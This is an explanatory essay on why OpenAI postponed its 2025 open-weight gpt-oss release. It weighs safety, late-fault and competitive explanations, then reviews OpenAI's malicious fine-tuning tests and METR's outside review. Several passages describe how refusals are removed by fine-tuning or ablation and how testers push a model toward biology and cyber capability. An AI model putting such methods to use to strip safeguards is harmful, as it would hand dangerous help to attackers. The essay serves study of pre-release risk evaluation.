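# Why OpenAI delayed its 2025 open-weight model, and how observers read the delays

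## From the announcement to the first postponement, January to June 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download, run and modify. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had announced the project on 31 March. He postponed the release on 10 June, citing an unexpected research result, and again on 11 July, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. Many accounts treat the two delays as one and attribute both to safety. Observers have also suspected that the model had a fault or that OpenAI wanted to time the release against competitors. The strength of each explanation depends partly on what OpenAI had promised in the spring, and how firmly.

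### What an open-weight model is

A finished language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* defines an open-weight model as one whose trained parameters are publicly accessible. Developers can analyse it and fine-tune it (train it further to change its behaviour) without the original training data. An open-source model in the strict sense also comes with its source code, training data and methods. In practice, people use the terms loosely. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025) pointed out that Meta presents its Llama models as open source although they fall short of the traditional definition. Altman used both terms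 for the same project.

ChatGPT, by contrast, runs on OpenAI's computers, which receive the user's text and send back only the answer. Programmers use OpenAI's models in much the same way, through an API that lets their own software send requests. Because the weights never leave the company, OpenAI can filter requests, close abusive accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model.

Publishing the weights ends that control for good. Once people have copies, the company can post a corrected version but cannot recall the old one. In the *gpt-oss model card*, the technical document that accompanied the 2025 release, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the model to get past its safety refusals or train it directly for harm, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. Developers who want the safeguards built into OpenAI's own services may have to add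 them themselves.

The same freedom has benign uses. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that his company had barred its employees from using the app made by the Chinese AI startup DeepSeek. Microsoft had nevertheless analysed DeepSeek's open model and altered it to remove what Smith called harmful side effects, and it could do so without DeepSeek's consent.

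### Why OpenAI had stopped, and what changed its mind

OpenAI had published a language model before, GPT-2, which it unveiled in February 2019 but at first withheld. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman recalled that some people at the company had been very concerned. He said the model was probably safe, but they did not know that. He regretted some of the language OpenAI had used and understood why people had taken it for hype and fear-mongering.

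OpenAI then had a commercial reason, as well as caution, for not releasing its language models openly. It offered GPT-3, the next model, through an API, and Altman told Stratechery that by then its leaders knew they "needed to be a company and offer products". OpenAI had also argued that Chinese firms would use open releases to improve their own models, as Goldman (2025) recounted in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day*. The gap in open releases after GPT-2 applied only to language models. OpenAI openly released other systems, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text; OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* mentions both.

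In January 2025 DeepSeek upset this arrangement with R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. R1 was free to use and download. Its release sent the US stock market down, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, and put American companies that had no open models in an awkward position. In the Stratechery interview, Altman attributed R1's impact more to its presentation than to its capability. DeepSeek had put a frontier model in a free service and let people watch it reason, while OpenAI hid its models' reasoning and so left room for "somebody else to have a viral moment".

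Altman made his best-known remark on the subject on 31 January, during a question session on Reddit. A user asked whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. In his reply, which eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”* reproduced, Altman said the company was discussing the idea and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". In a less-quoted part of the reply, he added that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority. Asked about DeepSeek in the same session, he conceded that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years", as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported.

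By March, Altman was close to an announcement. The Stratechery interviewer noted that OpenAI had warned the US government about companies building on DeepSeek's freely available models, and asked whether OpenAI should respond by making its own models freely available. Altman agreed that it should and told him to stay tuned. He said it was fair to call OpenAI too conservative in the past, though some caution is reasonable when the risks are unknown. He also said the technology would spread everywhere, and asked who would care whether a model that did something bad was OpenAI's or somebody else's, but added that he still wanted the company to act responsibly. His question is a rough form of the argument from marginal risk, which considers only the danger a release adds to that of models already available. His remarks left room for a safety delay, but he did not sound as if he expected one.

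### The announcement of 31 March

Altman announced the model on X on 31 March, in a post that Crouse (2025) quoted at length in *Developers Wanted*. He wrote that OpenAI had thought about an open model for a long time but had put other priorities first, and "now it feels important to do". The model would reason, like OpenAI's o1. OpenAI would hold events for developers, first in San Francisco within a couple of weeks and then in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, to gather feedback and later let them "play with early prototypes". Altman also promised generous terms of use. Meta's licence excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users, and he called such a rule "silly", which The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to release open-weight reasoning LLM without usage restrictions* took as a dig at Meta.

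OpenAI promised to evaluate the model, like any other, under its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it tracks dangerous capabilities and decides what safeguards a release needs. Altman said it would also do "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release". According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said this work involved internal teams and outside experts testing what hostile outsiders might achieve by fine-tuning the model. He also said the company would not release any model that might pose catastrophic risks.

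OpenAI made safety testing a condition of release from the first day. This could help explain the later delays, since the unusual tests it had publicly committed to might well have taken longer than planned. But OpenAI knew about the extra work in March, before it had given any date, and could have left time for it.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, gave customer demand as the motive. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, he listed fine-tuning for specialised tasks, running models on a customer's own premises and full control over data. Press accounts put more weight on rivals. Desmarais (2025), in *OpenAI to release new ‘open’ language model in coming months*, described OpenAI as under pressure from DeepSeek and from Meta's Llama 3. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, told Goldman that he did not see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek. He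 thought that value was moving from the models to the systems that businesses build around them, and that OpenAI wanted a presence where customers could not or would not send data to its servers.

Rao also expected the open model to be big, "but not too big", because he thought it must not compete with OpenAI's paid models. That prediction is hard to reconcile with what Altman later promised.

### From "the coming months" to June

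The March announcement gave no date. OpenAI likewise wrote only "in the coming months" on its form for developers, *Open model feedback*, and SiliconANGLE noted that the model was still under development. OpenAI also seems not to have settled some basic choices. At the TED conference on 11 April, Altman said that OpenAI had held its first community session the night before, "to kind of decide the parameters" of the model, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI’s Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2025). He may have been flattering the developers who came, but taken literally, his remark means that OpenAI was still deciding what to build less than three months before the end of June.

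He was much more definite about quality. He told the TED audience that the model would be "near the frontier" and that he thought it would be better than any open model then available. He said OpenAI had been late to act but would now do it really well. He accepted that some people would use the model in ways that he and his listeners might not like.

Altman gave a season for the release on 8 May, when he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Ted Budd worried that developers, particularly in poorer countries, would build on Chinese open models, and asked how important American leadership was in open and closed AI. Altman replied that it was important to lead in both. In Lima-Strong's transcript, he then promises an open-source release "this summer", which OpenAI expected to be "the leading model", and explains that the company wants developers everywhere to rely on American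 technology. In his written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) expressed only a wish to "open source very capable models" and gave no date.

The narrower target comes from press accounts of the delay. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025) gave the original plan as early summer, and The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* put it before the end of June. Altman had not named a month on 31 March, in his TED remarks about the model or in his answer to Budd, but he confirmed the June expectation when he cancelled it. OpenAI still met the summer date he gave the Senate, since it released the model on 5 August. The target it dropped in June was a working one, some weeks earlier than his public commitment, for a model whose design had apparently been under discussion in April. Software projects often miss such targets, so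 the delay doesn't need a dramatic explanation.

### The postponement of 10 June

Altman announced the delay on X, writing that OpenAI would take "a little more time with our open-weights model" and that people should expect it "later this summer but not june". He said this was because "our research team did something unexpected and quite amazing". He thought the result would be "very very worth the wait" but needed a bit longer.

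In his June post about the delay, Altman did not mention safety, tests, risks, misuse or the Preparedness Framework, although he had raised the framework himself in March. Counting the June delay as a safety delay therefore means assuming a motive he did not state. He had little reason to hide that motive, since he gave it for the second delay a month later.

Altman's post was vague, and reporters added their own interpretations. The Decoder wrote of unexpected "progress". Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI delays open-weight model launch to later this summer*, reported a "breakthrough", a stronger word than any Altman had used. Tom's Guide said he had not really explained the delay, but offered an optimistic guess that the researchers had found something to strengthen the model against competitors such as Mistral, a French company that had just released its first reasoning models. Tech.co's *OpenAI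 Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) was less optimistic, warning that even a slight delay could have a big impact in such a competitive market and that OpenAI had the most to lose. The Japanese site ASCII.jp (2025) noted that Altman had already promised the model repeatedly, at TED, in the Senate and on X.

None of this coverage identified the result. "Did something" most naturally means that the researchers had improved the model, or found a way to, and wanted time to finish, but readers can't check that from the post. A chief executive whose model was behind schedule or disappointing would also have reason to describe the delay this way. OpenAI had a record of missing release dates, too. Tom's Guide noted that GPT-5, the company's next flagship, had been due in May and had still not appeared.

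The competitive explanation has somewhat more support, though it is indirect. Altman had promised a model better than any open rival, and with new releases from Mistral, DeepSeek or Google, a model that could lead the field in April might no longer have done so in June. If the researchers had found a real improvement, delaying the model to include it would have helped keep that promise, so the delay could have had both a research reason and a competitive one. But Altman did not mention competitors in the post, and no one at OpenAI is on record in June as giving them as the reason.

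The June delay began for reasons of quality, but it may also have pushed safety work into July. OpenAI had committed to evaluating the model before release. If its researchers changed the model in June, the evaluators would have had to test the changed version, so they could not have finished until the changes were done.

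## The July postponement and the explanations offered at the time

After the June delay, the model had no public release date beyond "later this summer". On 9 July, Warren (2025) reported in The Verge article *OpenAI's open language model is imminent* that it could arrive as soon as the following week. His unnamed sources called it "similar to o3 mini", one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and expected it on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Hugging Face (a site where developers share models) and other large cloud services. OpenAI did not answer his request for comment in time. OODA Loop published an extract under the same title and other outlets repeated the story, but the comparison with o3-mini rests on Warren's sources.

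Two days before the postponement, Warren, a reporter with inside sources, wrote that OpenAI's release dates "often change like the wind" for reasons such as development problems, server capacity, rivals' announcements and leaks. He thus already regarded competition as an ordinary reason for OpenAI to move a launch. He still expected the model that month if all went well.

### What Altman and Clark said

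Altman announced the delay on X on Friday 11 July (12 July in some time zones). He said OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but needed "time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and he was not sure how long that would take. He added that released weights "can't be pulled back" and that "this is new for us and we want to get it right".

In the July post, Altman gave a reason that outsiders could at least look into, which he had not done in June. But he did not name the high-risk areas, and "additional" tests could mean that OpenAI had finished its planned tests and found something that called for more, or that the planned tests were running late. He did not report that any test had gone badly.

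In his own post, Aidan Clark, who led the open-model project, called the model "phenomenal" in capability, but said that OpenAI's bar for an open release was high and that the team wanted a model it was proud of "along every axis". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quoted his remark that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning retired in favour of a newer model.

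Clark's wording is broader than Altman's. "Every axis" includes safety, but it could also include how often the model makes things up, how well it follows instructions or whether it works properly in other people's software. His point about deprecation is just as broad, because OpenAI can't recall a buggy model any more than it can recall a dangerous one. Capability is the only thing Clark seems to rule out, since he had just praised it. The two posts are compatible if safety was the axis that still worried the team, and Clark may simply have been writing loosely. Still, a fault unrelated to safety would fit his post better than Altman's.

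Some headlines called the delay indefinite, which is accurate in that OpenAI gave no new date, but bettors expected the delay to be short. On the morning of 12 July, a Hacker News user reported that odds on the betting site Polymarket implied an 81% chance of a release before September.

### Kimi K2 and Grok 4

Earlier on 11 July, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. Such a model passes each piece of text through only a small part of its network, so about 32 billion of Kimi K2's parameters are active at once. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, judged it the best open model available "by a clear margin", with leading scores in coding. He thought Chinese open models were pulling further ahead of American ones, the best of which he said was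 "maybe" Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

K2 differed from the model OpenAI was preparing, though. OpenAI had promised a reasoning model, and K2 did not write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. K2 was also far too large to run on an ordinary computer, so even if it got more press coverage, OpenAI's model could still appeal to people who wanted to run a capable model on their own machines.

Elon Musk's company xAI had launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, a day after its Grok chatbot published antisemitic posts on X, some of them praising Hitler. People explaining OpenAI's delay that weekend cited both the strong new competitor and the safety scandal.

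### Taking the safety reason at face value

Several outlets accepted Altman's explanation. BGR found it sensible because OpenAI could not patch the model after release. It added that advanced models such as o3 could help people make biological weapons if their training did not prevent it. BGR cited no tests for this claim, but the claim gives "high-risk areas" a concrete meaning and identifies a danger that would justify holding back a finished model.

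PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) welcomed the wait for a different reason, hoping it would prevent something like Grok's "meltdown" or Google's AI Overviews telling users to eat rocks and glue. Those were embarrassing outputs from systems that xAI and Google ran themselves and could correct. Altman's argument about irreversibility applies much more strongly to a model that could help someone make a weapon. Both commentators used the word "safety", but tests that satisfied one might not satisfy the other.

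The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors AI incidents, classed the news as background rather than as an incident or hazard. Its page, *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), describes postponing a release for more tests as "a responsible governance and safety practice". This does not independently support Altman's explanation, because the OECD was classifying news articles that reported it.

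The main reason to believe the safety explanation is that it matches the extra testing OpenAI had promised in March. The timing is harder to explain, because OpenAI had known from the start what an open release involved but postponed the launch only about a week before it was due. A late test result, a late request from a reviewer or testing that overran would each explain this, and Altman's post is consistent with all three.

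### The rumour of a late fault

On 13 July Yuchen Jin, who posts about AI on X, gave a different explanation in a post that Gizmodo (2025) embedded. He called the rumours about Kimi "fun" but wrote that, from what he had heard, OpenAI's model was much smaller than K2 and "super powerful". He said the company had "realized a big issue just before release", for a reason he described as frankly absurd and could not share.

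Jin's account is a rumour. He did not claim to have seen the problem himself, named no source and did not say what the issue was. Gizmodo reported talk of a "major technical issue" based on developer chatter and included no reply from OpenAI to Jin's account. Jin was right about the size, since the name of the larger released model, gpt-oss-120b, indicates 120 billion parameters, far below a trillion. That suggests he may have been talking to someone informed, but it is weak support for the rest of his account because, according to Warren, OpenAI had been demonstrating the model to developers and researchers for months. Quite a few outsiders could therefore have known roughly how big it was without knowing why it was late.

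The rumour fits the timing well, because a company that finds a serious defect days before a launch has to postpone, whatever it knew in March. It also fits Clark's description of the model as phenomenal in capability but not ready.

Jin's account may be consistent with Altman's. The "big issue" could have been a safety problem, such as a gap in the model's refusals or an unexpected result in a test for dangerous knowledge. The accounts conflict only if the problem had nothing to do with safety and Altman cited safety as a more respectable excuse. Jin's post doesn't include enough detail to determine whether that happened.

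Gizmodo also wrote that retraining could push the launch closer to the autumn. Retraining might have meant starting again from scratch, but it might also have meant going back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and repeating only the last stage of training, which could take far less time than Gizmodo allowed for.

### Fear of being outshone

Users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, most often suspected that Kimi K2 had caused the delay in a thread martinald (2025) posted, *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model*. Less than an hour after the thread began, a user called krackers guessed that OpenAI's results were "worse than K2". Another, adidoit, wondered whether the timing was a coincidence and argued that OpenAI could not risk a "middle-of-the-pack" release. A third suspected the company of last-minute work to raise its benchmark scores. None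 of them offered inside knowledge. They relied on the timing and on Altman's promise of the best open model available, which gave OpenAI a motive to delay a weaker one.

Professional observers were more careful in linking the delay to competition. Phillips wrote in the South China Morning Post article *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* that the delay highlighted OpenAI's difficulty in keeping pace with Chinese open models. He presented this as context and did not say that it caused the delay. He also reported that the model "may take more time to develop", which goes beyond Altman's statement about testing. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family of open models, owns the newspaper, as the article disclosed.

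The only denial from inside OpenAI came from someone who told Lambert it was "very likely not true" that Kimi had caused the delay. The unnamed employee had an obvious interest in saying so, and "very likely" suggests that they had not taken part in the decision. But Lambert, who passed the denial on, had no reason to protect OpenAI, which he described as "on the back foot". Jin also disputed the Kimi theory, offering his rumour of a late fault as a correction to it.

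The timing also somewhat weakens the theory that K2 caused the delay. K2 came out on the day OpenAI announced the postponement, so unless OpenAI knew what was coming, it would have had to assess K2 and call off its own launch within hours. That was possible, since Moonshot's published scores allowed a quick comparison, but the decision would have been hasty, and waiting alone would not have improved the unfinished model much.

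On 30 July Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, wondered whether "part of the reason" for the delay was that OpenAI wanted its model to be notably better than the open models Chinese laboratories had released that month (Willison, 2025). Besides K2, he listed a series of models that Alibaba's Qwen team began releasing on 21 July and two that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 28 July. The Qwen and Z.ai releases came at least ten days after OpenAI postponed its model on 11 July, so they can't have caused the postponement, but they could have led OpenAI to hold the model for longer. Willison presented his explanation as a suspicion and cited no source at OpenAI.

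Altman had considered competitors in timing an open model before. In an October 2022 email, he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run at home, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email, quoted by Willison (2026), surfaced in 2026 in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. It makes a competitive motive in 2025 more believable in general, but the strategy it describes is to release first, which would have been a reason to hurry in July 2025.

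Theories about Grok 4 had less evidence behind them and contradicted each other. One Hacker News user suggested that OpenAI was making late changes to compete with it, while others thought the company was distancing its launch from xAI's, either to avoid looking like a competitor or to avoid being associated with the scandal. Gizmodo also mentioned that Meta was hiring away OpenAI's researchers, but reported nothing connecting those departures to the open model.

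### Whether testing an open model is theatre

Some Hacker News users rejected the safety explanation. Havoc called it "pointless security theatre" because the community had long known how to strip safeguards from open models. Another user cited the uncensored versions of Meta's Llama that people had made by fine-tuning. Krackers argued that no serious engineer would delay for safety when ablation, which disables the parts of a network responsible for refusals, undoes safety training.

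OpenAI acknowledged that these commenters were right about refusals. If the July tests had checked only whether the model refused dangerous requests, the results would have shown little about what it would do if someone malicious controlled it.

But tests can also measure what a model can do without its safeguards. Testers remove the refusals themselves, or train the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, and then see how much it helps with tasks such as developing a biological weapon. These tests are more useful when safeguards are easy to remove, because the developer must then plan for a model without them. If the results are bad, the developer can keep the weights private or build a model that lacks the dangerous skill. Krackers overlooks this kind of test, and so infers too quickly from the fact that safeguards can be removed that the delay was about performance.

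After the release, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, endorsed this kind of standard, in which a company tests whether an adversarially fine-tuned version of its model crosses an absolute danger threshold and whether it would make matters substantially worse than existing open models do. Mowshowitz thought this the right rule for anyone set on releasing weights, provided that different results would have stopped the release. Even rigorous tests are for show if the company would have published the weights regardless.

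Another Hacker News user, ryao, objected to all safety tests for language models. Ryao argued that cars, planes and elevators have safety tests, but nobody dies because a model produces text its makers dislike. This is a fair complaint about tests for offensive or embarrassing output, but it has little force against tests of whether a model gives real help with a weapon, unless one believes that no model could.

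### What later evidence could show

If safety caution caused the delay, OpenAI should have done identifiable safety work between 11 July and the release on 5 August, such as running new tests, responding to outside reviewers or changing the model as a result. The tests did not need to find danger, since a company can postpone a launch to check something and get a reassuring answer. Evidence that OpenAI had finished all its safety work before 11 July would cast much more doubt on the safety explanation than reassuring test results would. The statement in the model card's introduction that safety is "foundational to our approach to open models" is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI could have written it after any kind of testing.

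Evidence of a late fault might include a second round of training, a difference between the version early testers used and the one OpenAI released, or a later account by someone who worked on the model. There might also be no evidence, because a successful repair removes it. The absence of any report of a fault would therefore be only weak evidence against Jin's rumour, while a named participant's description of one would be strong evidence for it.

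The competitive explanation makes a more demanding prediction, that OpenAI used the delay to improve its model and released it with a clear lead over K2 and the Qwen models, or at least with comparisons chosen to suggest one. If gpt-oss was roughly level with models that OpenAI already knew about on 11 July, the delay would have gained the company little advantage, though it might have tried to pull ahead and failed.

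Whether the safety testing was theatre depends on how the tests were designed. The charge would be more credible if OpenAI had mainly tested whether the model refused harmful requests, or had set no result that would stop it from releasing the weights. Testing a version deliberately modified to cause harm, against a threshold set in advance, would be strong evidence against the charge, but it would not alone prove that OpenAI postponed the launch to run those tests.

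## What the safety documents show about the delay

OpenAI published a model card and a research paper describing its safety tests on 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss. The paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), describes how OpenAI's staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, also published an account of its review of that work. None of these documents explains the July postponement, but they contain enough clues to date some of the tests.

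### Testing the model an attacker would have

Google and Meta had estimated the harm their open models might do by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead used a method they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which the developer fine-tunes the model as an attacker might before releasing it.

OpenAI first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained separate versions to be better at dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. It trained the biology version on specialist questions, with access to a web browser, and the cybersecurity version on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program or system to recover a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release either version.

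The imagined attacker has technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of, say, seven figures in US dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI used its own internal training tools, which are probably better than most real attackers have, but the test was less severe in other ways. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they used fairly little training data and simple supporting software, and that an attacker might gain more by teaching the model biology that OpenAI had filtered out.

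OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to High capability under its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The answer to that second question depends on which other models are available at the time, whereas the High threshold is meant to be absolute.

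### What the tests found

Fine-tuning made the most difference in biology. On a test of long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the maliciously fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so testing it alone would not have revealed this capability.

The model did worse on practical laboratory problems. For a new test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote up 52 procedures from their own work that were not available online, then added mistakes for the model to diagnose. In the model card, OpenAI reported that no model reached 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. On ProtocolQA, a similar test based on published procedures, every model scored below the 54% expert baseline. OpenAI had given gpt-oss extra training aimed at this weakness.

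OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed reasoning model that it had already judged to be below High. In Wallace and colleagues' biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down, and scored lower on everything else. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. In a later report on another model, SecureBio said these tests cover virology troubleshooting, work with especially worrying human pathogens, standard methods of molecular biology, and knowledge that only a handful of experts have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with a browser.

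The cybersecurity results were weaker. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model came within three points of o3, but its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, four of which it rated easy, where an attack requires chaining several steps. Every model scored 0% without help, and the two documents disagree about whether hints made any difference. In many of its failures, the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical when searching public code for flaws but would probably alert the defenders of a live system.

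OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. How reassuring this is depends partly on whether OpenAI had assessed o3 correctly. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations and missed only on ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's assessment of o3 therefore depended heavily on that one test.

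OpenAI had also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering hazardous material from the training data and roughly halving several biology datasets. Halving the datasets seems to have achieved little, because gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the same cuts. The cuts also can't explain the July delay, because OpenAI made them in the first stage of training.

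### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on debugging laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, updated an old virology test and tried better supporting software for the cybersecurity model.

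OpenAI declined three recommendations that the reviewers had marked urgent. One was to use the better software in all the tests, which OpenAI thought would gain little. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it imperfectly represents real laboratory work. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap.

METR made seventeen of the recommendations. According to METR, OpenAI indicated that it had adopted nine of them, although METR's own table adds up to eight. METR had marked six as urgent and considered five of these done. It considered the sixth, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, only partly addressed. OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the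 reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

This leaves the charge of security theatre partly open. OpenAI tested a version deliberately modified to cause harm, which is the kind of test that critics making this charge assume is missing. If its statement to METR is accurate, OpenAI also set a limit in advance, but nobody outside the company can check where the limit was or whether gpt-oss came close to it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly describes misuse tests in general as often opaque, which may keep hazardous information from spreading but makes the tests' quality hard to verify. The risk of spreading such information is a stronger reason to withhold test questions than to withhold a pass mark, from which an attacker would learn very little.

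It is also unclear whether bad results would have stopped the release. In the August 2025 abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the later conference version, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited. They may have changed the wording only because the conference, ICLR, reviews papers anonymously and the original identified them as OpenAI staff.

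METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to how the draft and the published paper differed on the thresholds. METR said the approval process had not changed its conclusions. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

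### Dating the tests

Most of the evidence about timing comes from the rival models that OpenAI used for comparison, because their release dates are public.

| Work | What the documents state | What follows about the date |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's tests of fine-tuned gpt-oss | SecureBio compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528 and finished before Kimi K2 came out | Finished between 28 May and 11 July |
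| Comparison with Kimi K2 | OpenAI added it partway through, when the model came out | 11 July or later |
| Comparison with Qwen 3 Thinking | OpenAI added it partway through, but did not name the exact version | Probably 21 July or later |
| METR's review | METR first saw results for o4-mini, and gpt-oss experiments followed | No date |
| Writing the paper | The authors cite a document of 17 July and a web page they visited on 1 August | Still under way four days before release |

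The Qwen model that OpenAI used came out after SecureBio had finished comparing gpt-oss with R1-0528, so it can't have been one of Alibaba's first Qwen 3 models, which appeared in April, before R1-0528. It was almost certainly from the series that Alibaba began releasing on 21 July. Zvi Mowshowitz presumed that it was the largest, with 235 billion parameters.

OpenAI had done substantial safety testing before 11 July. It had a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, which an outside organisation had finished testing in biology. Altman's word "additional" was accurate in that sense, and he did not invent a testing programme to excuse the delay. OpenAI also did safety work during the delay, comparing gpt-oss with at least one model that was not yet public when he postponed the launch. But it can hardly have postponed the launch to run that comparison, and the documents do not establish that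 safety work was the reason for the delay.

The changes that the reviewers asked for are better candidates for Altman's additional tests, but nobody has published when OpenAI made them. METR's review period of 14 business days would fit within the delay if it began on Monday 14 July, as it would then have ended on 31 July, just before the release. But it could also have run from 23 June to 11 July, allowing for the Independence Day holiday. The order of events gives some reason to prefer an earlier date. METR wrote that OpenAI ran its gpt-oss experiments in light of the reviewers' advice, and SecureBio had tested a fine-tuned gpt-oss before Kimi K2 appeared. If SecureBio's version came from those experiments, the advice must have arrived before the postponement. Some of the work could still have fallen in late July if OpenAI later trained a new version to act on the advice.

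OpenAI had another reason to be more careful in July. On 17 July, six days after the postponement, it published the safety document for ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that it treated as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues wrote that this classification made it "especially important" to evaluate gpt-oss in the same field. OpenAI was probably classifying ChatGPT Agent at about the time it postponed the open model, and might well have wanted to check again a model whose weights it could never recall. That would explain why a risk OpenAI had known about since March seemed more pressing in July. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not connected the two decisions.

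Wallace and colleagues tested a "near-final checkpoint", while the model card gives results for the release version, so OpenAI changed the model at least slightly after saving that checkpoint. Developers routinely make final adjustments like this, but the change could also have been a late repair of the kind Yuchen Jin's rumour suggested. The documents give neither a date nor a reason for it.

### How rivals made the release look safer

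When SecureBio ran its tests, it treated R1-0528 as the most capable open model available, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher. By 5 August, OpenAI could report that Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology, and it cited this as confirmation that its release would not significantly advance the field. Waiting had therefore improved the case for release even if OpenAI had done nothing to make the model safer, because other companies had meanwhile made more dangerous knowledge available and gpt-oss could add less.

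This doesn't mean OpenAI waited for that to happen. A lead of 3 to 5 points over R1-0528 was small, and OpenAI might have accepted it. Its finding that gpt-oss was below the High capability threshold did not depend on competitors. The new Chinese models also made the release easier to defend on safety grounds but made it harder for OpenAI to promise the best open model in the world.

The comparison is rough because OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models or give them the same browsing tools, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. That would make the true marginal risk of gpt-oss smaller than the scores suggest. But gpt-oss did significantly better than its open rivals on TroubleshootingBench even before malicious fine-tuning, and Mowshowitz thought one of OpenAI's charts showed a "potentially substantial jump". He added that gpt-oss would be much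 faster and cheaper to run than the much larger Kimi K2, though he was unsure whether this mattered to criminals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their scores did not account for ease of use.

Mowshowitz's larger worry was that the process can repeat. OpenAI had made a more effective model and released it because it was not *too much* more effective than what was already available. The next developer can use gpt-oss as its baseline and do the same. If every company may exceed the best open model by four points, five releases could add twenty points without any single large increase. Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI's restraint would achieve little if Chinese companies and Meta were going to release their models regardless, so a rule against any increase would work only if everyone followed it.

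Wallace and colleagues raised the same problem in their paper. They cautioned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open models to High or beyond "even without any clear step change improvements". OpenAI's use of the High threshold is supposed to prevent this, which is another reason the threshold's secrecy matters.

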